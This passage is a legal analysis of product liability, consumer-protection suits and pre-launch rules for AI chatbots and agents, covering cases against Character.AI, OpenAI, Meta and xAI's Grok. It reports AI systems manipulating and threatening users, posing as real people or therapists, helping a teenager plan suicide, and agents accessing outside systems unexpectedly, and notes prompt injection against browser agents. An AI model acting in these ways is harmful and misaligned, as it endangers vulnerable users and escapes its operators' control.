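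OpenAI's missing test of long conversations falls between these cases. No public record shows that anyone asked for it before GPT-4o came out in May 2024. But in extended conversations in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. This started a discussion inside OpenAI, more than a year before GPT-4o's launch, about models that might manipulate people.

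## What courts, laws and outside auditors require before launch

Most American law on consumer chatbots still applies after an alleged injury, when someone sues and a court may have to decide what the company could reasonably have done before release. A few newer laws require particular safeguards from launch, and six large AI companies have told the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026.

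### How a court judges a missing safeguard

Product liability law lets an injured person sue a product's maker. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the design was unsafe, even if the product worked as intended. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. Either claim can rest on negligence, which requires proof that the maker was careless, or on strict liability, which in principle requires only proof that a defect caused the injury.

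States disagree about what makes a design defective. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the plaintiff has to describe that alternative and show that it was feasible. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to require this, and it looks mainly at whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In California, a plaintiff can rely on either consumer expectations or a comparison of risks and benefits. Under the comparison, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

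A jury weighing risks and benefits uses much the same figures as a company deciding whether to add a safeguard, but the jury counts all the harm, not just the share the company bears. It can therefore fault a company for leaving out a safeguard that would have lost the company money.

The plaintiff must still prove that the safeguard would have prevented the injury, which can be the hardest part. Parental controls help only if a parent turns them on, and a teenager may ignore a crisis message. Causation is easier to prove with Grok's image edits, because Grok would not have produced the picture if it had refused the request.

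Developers may also argue that the test suits language models badly. As National Law Review describes the argument, nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, so there is no specific design choice to compare with an alternative. This is a serious difficulty for claims about a model's training, but much less so for claims about product-level safeguards, because an age check or an off switch is ordinary software that a company either built or didn't.

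### What a later repair can prove

When a company builds a safeguard soon after an injury, that is often the best evidence that it could have built one earlier. Character.AI said it developed its model for teenagers in about a month, and X blocked revealing edits of real people 16 days after use of the editing feature surged. But the rules of evidence limit how a plaintiff can use such facts.

In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a safety measure added after an injury to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The rule exists mainly because companies might delay safety measures that could be used as evidence of fault. A judge may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that the measure was feasible, if the company disputes that. A company can therefore keep the measure out of the trial by conceding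 that it was feasible. This concession establishes part of the plaintiff's case, but the jury may never learn how quickly the company acted.

California, where the Raine family sued OpenAI, has a similar rule for negligence but not for strict liability. Its Supreme Court reasoned in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that a mass manufacturer is unlikely to leave a product unrepaired and invite more lawsuits just to keep evidence from one jury. Lawyers usually plead both strict liability and negligence. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, has a separate defective design count under each. A jury might therefore have to consider OpenAI's later safeguards when deciding the strict liability count but disregard them when deciding negligence.

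Several kinds of evidence from the earlier cases probably fall outside these rules altogether:

- Measures that a company took before the plaintiff's injury. Character.AI's crisis pop-up of October 2024 came too late for Sewell Setzer, but someone injured in 2025 could cite its failures freely.
- Measures by other companies. Microsoft tightened its image generator in January 2024, almost two years before the surge of Grok images. Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 only to the defendant's own measures.
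- Admissions. OpenAI's statement that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations describes a fault and does not repair it, although a court could treat parts of the same post differently.
- Requests made before the harm. If Meta's staff asked for parental controls and managers refused, no later repair is needed to show that the company had an alternative.

The most damaging evidence against a company shows that a safeguard was available and that someone turned it down. Plaintiffs can seldom get this evidence without a court order for internal records, so for many families the first ruling that matters is whether the case may go ahead.

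### Is a chatbot app a product?

Character.AI tried to end Megan Garcia's case over Sewell's death before that stage. It argued that strict product liability did not apply because its app was a service, and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando rejected most of the company's arguments.

Courts have long refused to treat ideas and words as products, so a reader cannot bring a product liability claim over the ideas in a book. Judge Conway separated Character.AI's app from what its characters said, and held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design. She relied partly on a Florida ruling that the Lyft ride-hailing app was a product for a claim that its design had distracted a driver. Garcia's design claims included the lack of three safeguards: age confirmation, a way to report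 problems and a way to exclude indecent content. They also included the characters' human mannerisms, a design choice that made safeguards more necessary.

Conway was not ready to call a chatbot's output speech at that stage, but she did not rule out that it could be protected. She found that Garcia had adequately alleged that Character.AI owed users a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She also allowed a claim that characters deceived users by posing as real people and therapists. She let the case continue against Google as an alleged component supplier, based on Garcia's claims that the app was built on Google's technology and that Google had helped to integrate it. Google told reporters that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it", according to Futurism.

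The component theory could matter for products such as the Kumma bear. Under the Florida rule Conway applied, a supplier may be liable if its component was defective, or if it was substantially involved in a design that made the finished product defective. Selling API access to a general model might not count as substantial involvement.

Because the case settled, no jury tested Garcia's allegations. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warned that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope". Character.AI stressed that the court had not been ready to rule on all its arguments. Conway did decide whether the app is a product for claims about its design, so Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* goes too far in saying that the ruling left that question open. However, her answer binds no other court.

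Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) groups Garcia with other federal rulings based on what software does and how a company designed it. Social media companies in those cases had also argued that they offered services rather than products. In K.G.M. v. Meta, a case about addictive social media, a California state court instead declined to extend product liability to the platforms, but a jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Having its chatbot classified as a service may therefore help a company less than it hopes, though plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence.

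Some plaintiffs sue over chatbots as services rather than products. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a suit filed in March 2026 in which the insurer Nippon Life treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped someone litigate against the insurer. Google, contrary to Garcia's position, argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims. It made this argument in May when it asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

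Other rulings against OpenAI have been procedural. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg let a family's suit over a murder-suicide continue even though a related case was already under way in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The coordinated California cases, which include the Raine family's, may produce a more important ruling, because one judge will handle their shared legal questions.

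### Suits over promises of safety

A company can also break the law by describing its product as safer than it is. In a consumer protection suit, a state usually has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. The state doesn't have to propose a better chatbot design, and in many states it doesn't have to prove that the statement injured any particular person.

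Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, claiming that the company knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks, as the Associated Press reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The state combined consumer protection claims with product liability and other injury claims, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. It also accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent.

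Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate complaints against OpenAI on October 14. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix write that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and that the second concerns children's data. The states cite guardrails that users could easily get around and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

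Texas sued OpenAI on October 23, also under consumer protection law. *Texas’s lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI’s misleading safety claims* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) is an analysis of the petition that Hetzscholdt credits to ChatGPT-6, a product of the company being sued. According to the analysis, Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation, an order keeping ChatGPT from minors in the state, and an order stopping OpenAI from releasing new models to Texans until a court-approved evaluator has approved their safeguards. One of the suit's two legal grounds is doubtful, according to the analysis, because most of the Texas law on children's online safety covers services where users interact with one another, and a private chat with ChatGPT does not obviously qualify.

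In November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order but not damages. It focuses on agents that broke into outside systems, including the Hugging Face incident, and alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their models.

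The states quote the companies' public reassurances and call them false, while the groups quote the companies' public warnings, including Altman's and Dario Amodei's remarks about catastrophe, and treat them as true. When a company admits a danger, it weakens the case that it deceived customers but helps plaintiffs who say it knew the product was unsafe. Anthropic's published failure rate for its browser agent would have both effects.

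Deception suits also do little against a company that promises nothing. FoloToy did not advertise strong guardrails for its bear, so it made fewer claims that could be challenged as false. Meta published dozens of statements about Muse's safeguards that customers and regulators can check. If lawyers respond by advising companies to publish less, the gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in their survey of agents could grow.

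OpenAI's known defences mostly address the claims about injury. In a private suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument that it could not have known is strong if the chats looked like ordinary questions, but weaker if a reviewer would have recognised a threat. OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which the plaintiff, a widow, says cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

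The speech defence is less likely to succeed against legal claims over advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. A company can instead argue that a phrase such as "built with safety in mind" is too vague to mislead anyone. That argument could work for a slogan, but it is harder to make about a specific promise of what a parent will be told.

### Duties that apply before release

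Neither kind of lawsuit establishes exactly what a company must do before launch, but the rules below come closer. The penalties are maximums, except in California, where the figure is a minimum award.

| Rule | In force | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | November 5, 2025 | A procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts; regular notices that the companion is not human | $15,000 a day |
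| California's companion chatbot law | January 1, 2026 | A published procedure on suicide and self-harm; extra protections for known minors | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| EU Digital Services Act | August 2023 for the first very large platforms | A risk assessment before adding a feature likely to have a critical impact | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act: banned practices | February 2, 2025, with later additions | No systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher |
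| EU AI Act: most capable general models | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Adversarial testing and reduction of large-scale risks | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: chatbots | August 2, 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |

The two state laws are the closest the United States has to a legal precondition for launching a companion chatbot, because they bar companies from running one without a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Lawyer Ex Machina's *Personalized Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) summarised California's version as pop-up reminders plus protocols that prevent self-harm content and direct users to crisis centres. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also show a break reminder every three hours and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing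 sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

These protections have large gaps. A child who entered an adult's birth date may not count as a "known" minor. A chatbot that flirts with a 14-year-old in words, as Meta's standards allowed, does not necessarily break the rule on explicit material. Neither state requires companies to prove before release that their crisis procedures work in long conversations. From July 2027, California will require annual reports that include the number of crisis referrals. That number has the same weakness as OpenAI's count in the Raine case.

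It is also unclear which chatbots the laws cover. California's definition of a companion chatbot includes systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT plausibly qualifies, since many people confide in it. AI Mode in Google's search engine is a less obvious case. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a suit filed on November 4, says that a 13-year-old girl became unable to stop using AI Mode on her school laptop and that it helped her plan her suicide. Her claims include one under the California law, so a court may have to decide whether a search tool can be a companion chatbot.

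New York's penalty comes to about $5.5 million for a full year of violations, which would have hurt Character.AI but is negligible for Meta. California's $1,000 per violation could add up to much more, because injured users can sue for themselves.

The European rules impose much larger fines, and the Digital Services Act applies most directly to Grok. It required X to assess the risks before adding any feature likely to have a critical impact, which seems clearly to include one-click editing of strangers' photographs. However, a company that assesses the risks badly can still launch the feature.

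The EU's revised directive on liability for defective products applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so companies can't argue otherwise, as Character.AI did in Florida. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) lists the directive among the reasons to expect more product liability cases over AI. The directive also says that a product is not defective merely because a better one came out later, so a European plaintiff can't win just by pointing to an update.

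The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has asked companies about testing but has not required it. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children, before and after release. It also asked how they approve characters and make money from engagement. The companies had to answer, but the inquiry set no standard for their products. Its main value is that answers given under a legal order could show whether a company never planned a missing safeguard or considered and rejected it.

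### Auditors, safety teams and bills before Congress

The White House commitments have closer deadlines. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord in September. Each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

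These commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its December promise by signing a contract before the auditor had tested anything. The commitments also do not require a favourable audit before release. Large AI companies have kept only about half of the White House safety commitments they made in 2023, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

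The controls have limited value for consumers because of what they cover. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits the Hugging Face incident well, and might also cover the flaws Meta's engineers found in Muse before launch and perhaps Muse's reading of Signal notifications. It does not cover a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it. The six companies also do not include Character.AI, Perplexity or FoloToy.

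An internal team can be more useful than an annual auditor because it sees each update before release. But Meta already had child safety staff, and X's safety staff reportedly warned about Grok. Those teams lacked the power to stop a launch. It is unclear from the accord's published deadlines whether the new teams will have that power.

Several bills in Congress would create firmer duties. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle the question Conway faced. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue, and states could pass stronger protections, according to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*. The bill would make compensation easier to seek but would not require anyone to approve a product before release. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would require age verification and bar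 companion chatbots for minors. Separate proposals would regulate the most advanced models. None of these is law, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care towards minors that includes testing for safety and publishing the results. It points to ChatGPT for Teens, which Common Sense Media rated an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026 because it did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group thinks such a law would probably have made OpenAI find and fix this fault before release. That is plausible, because the fault appeared in conversations about suicide and eating disorders, which any sensible test for teenagers would include. But the law would have to specify how long and difficult the tests must be,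 or a company could pass with short, easy conversations.

### Which rules would have reached the missing safeguards

The table shows how the rules in force in early December 2026 would probably apply if the products in the earlier cases launched now. The last column gives the most promising legal claim if someone were harmed anyway. The entries are judgments, since courts have settled very few of these points.

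| Missing or weak safeguard | Duty before launch | Claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: more red teaming, test of long conversations | EU testing duty, without a specified conversation length | Negligence or defective design |
| ChatGPT: sycophancy test, holding back the April 2025 update | Possibly the EU duty on large-scale risks | Negligence; OpenAI has admitted the error |
| ChatGPT: self-harm training, filter and human review | State laws require a crisis procedure, but not human review | Defective design |
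| ChatGPT: age prediction, parental controls, trusted contacts | None specific | Defective design, if the safeguard would have prevented the harm |
| Character.AI: crisis pop-up | New York and California | Defective design, following Garcia |
| Character.AI: teenagers' model, parental controls | California covers some sexual content for known minors | Defective design, following Garcia |
| Meta AI: parental controls, limits on romantic and underage characters | California, in part | Negligence; in New Mexico, the court's order against Meta |
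| Grok: block on revealing edits, image limits, age check | EU risk assessment; EU ban on "nudification" tools | Defective design, including for people who never used Grok |
| Kumma: limits on sexual content | California, if the bear counts as a companion | Defective design, possibly also against the model's supplier |
| Business platforms: optional guardrails | EU duty to disclose AI | Depends on the platform, its customer and their contract |
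| Comet, Claude for Chrome and Atlas: injection defences, approval steps, filters, logged-out mode | None specific to prompt injection | Negligence, or deception if the company overstated its defences |
| Muse: encryption, control over apps | None specific; the accord may cover unexpected access | Deception, if Meta breaks or misstates a promise |
| Muse: approval before sharing an address, check on unprompted messages | None specific | Negligence or defective design |

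Whether people who never used Grok can sue over it depends on an old rule. Florida and many other states let foreseeable bystanders sue over a defective product, so a pedestrian can sue the maker of a car with bad brakes. A woman whose photograph was altered with Grok has a similar argument, which is strong because she never agreed to terms of service that the company could use against her.

Browser agents have the least protection in the table, but the Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU has already passed, could change this. Its main duties are due to apply from December 11, 2027, and will require products with digital elements to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Browsers are among the products that will need closer checks, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators will have to decide whether prompt injection,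 a weakness every language model shares, counts as a known vulnerability. If it does, warning users about it would no longer be enough for a company to sell a browser agent.
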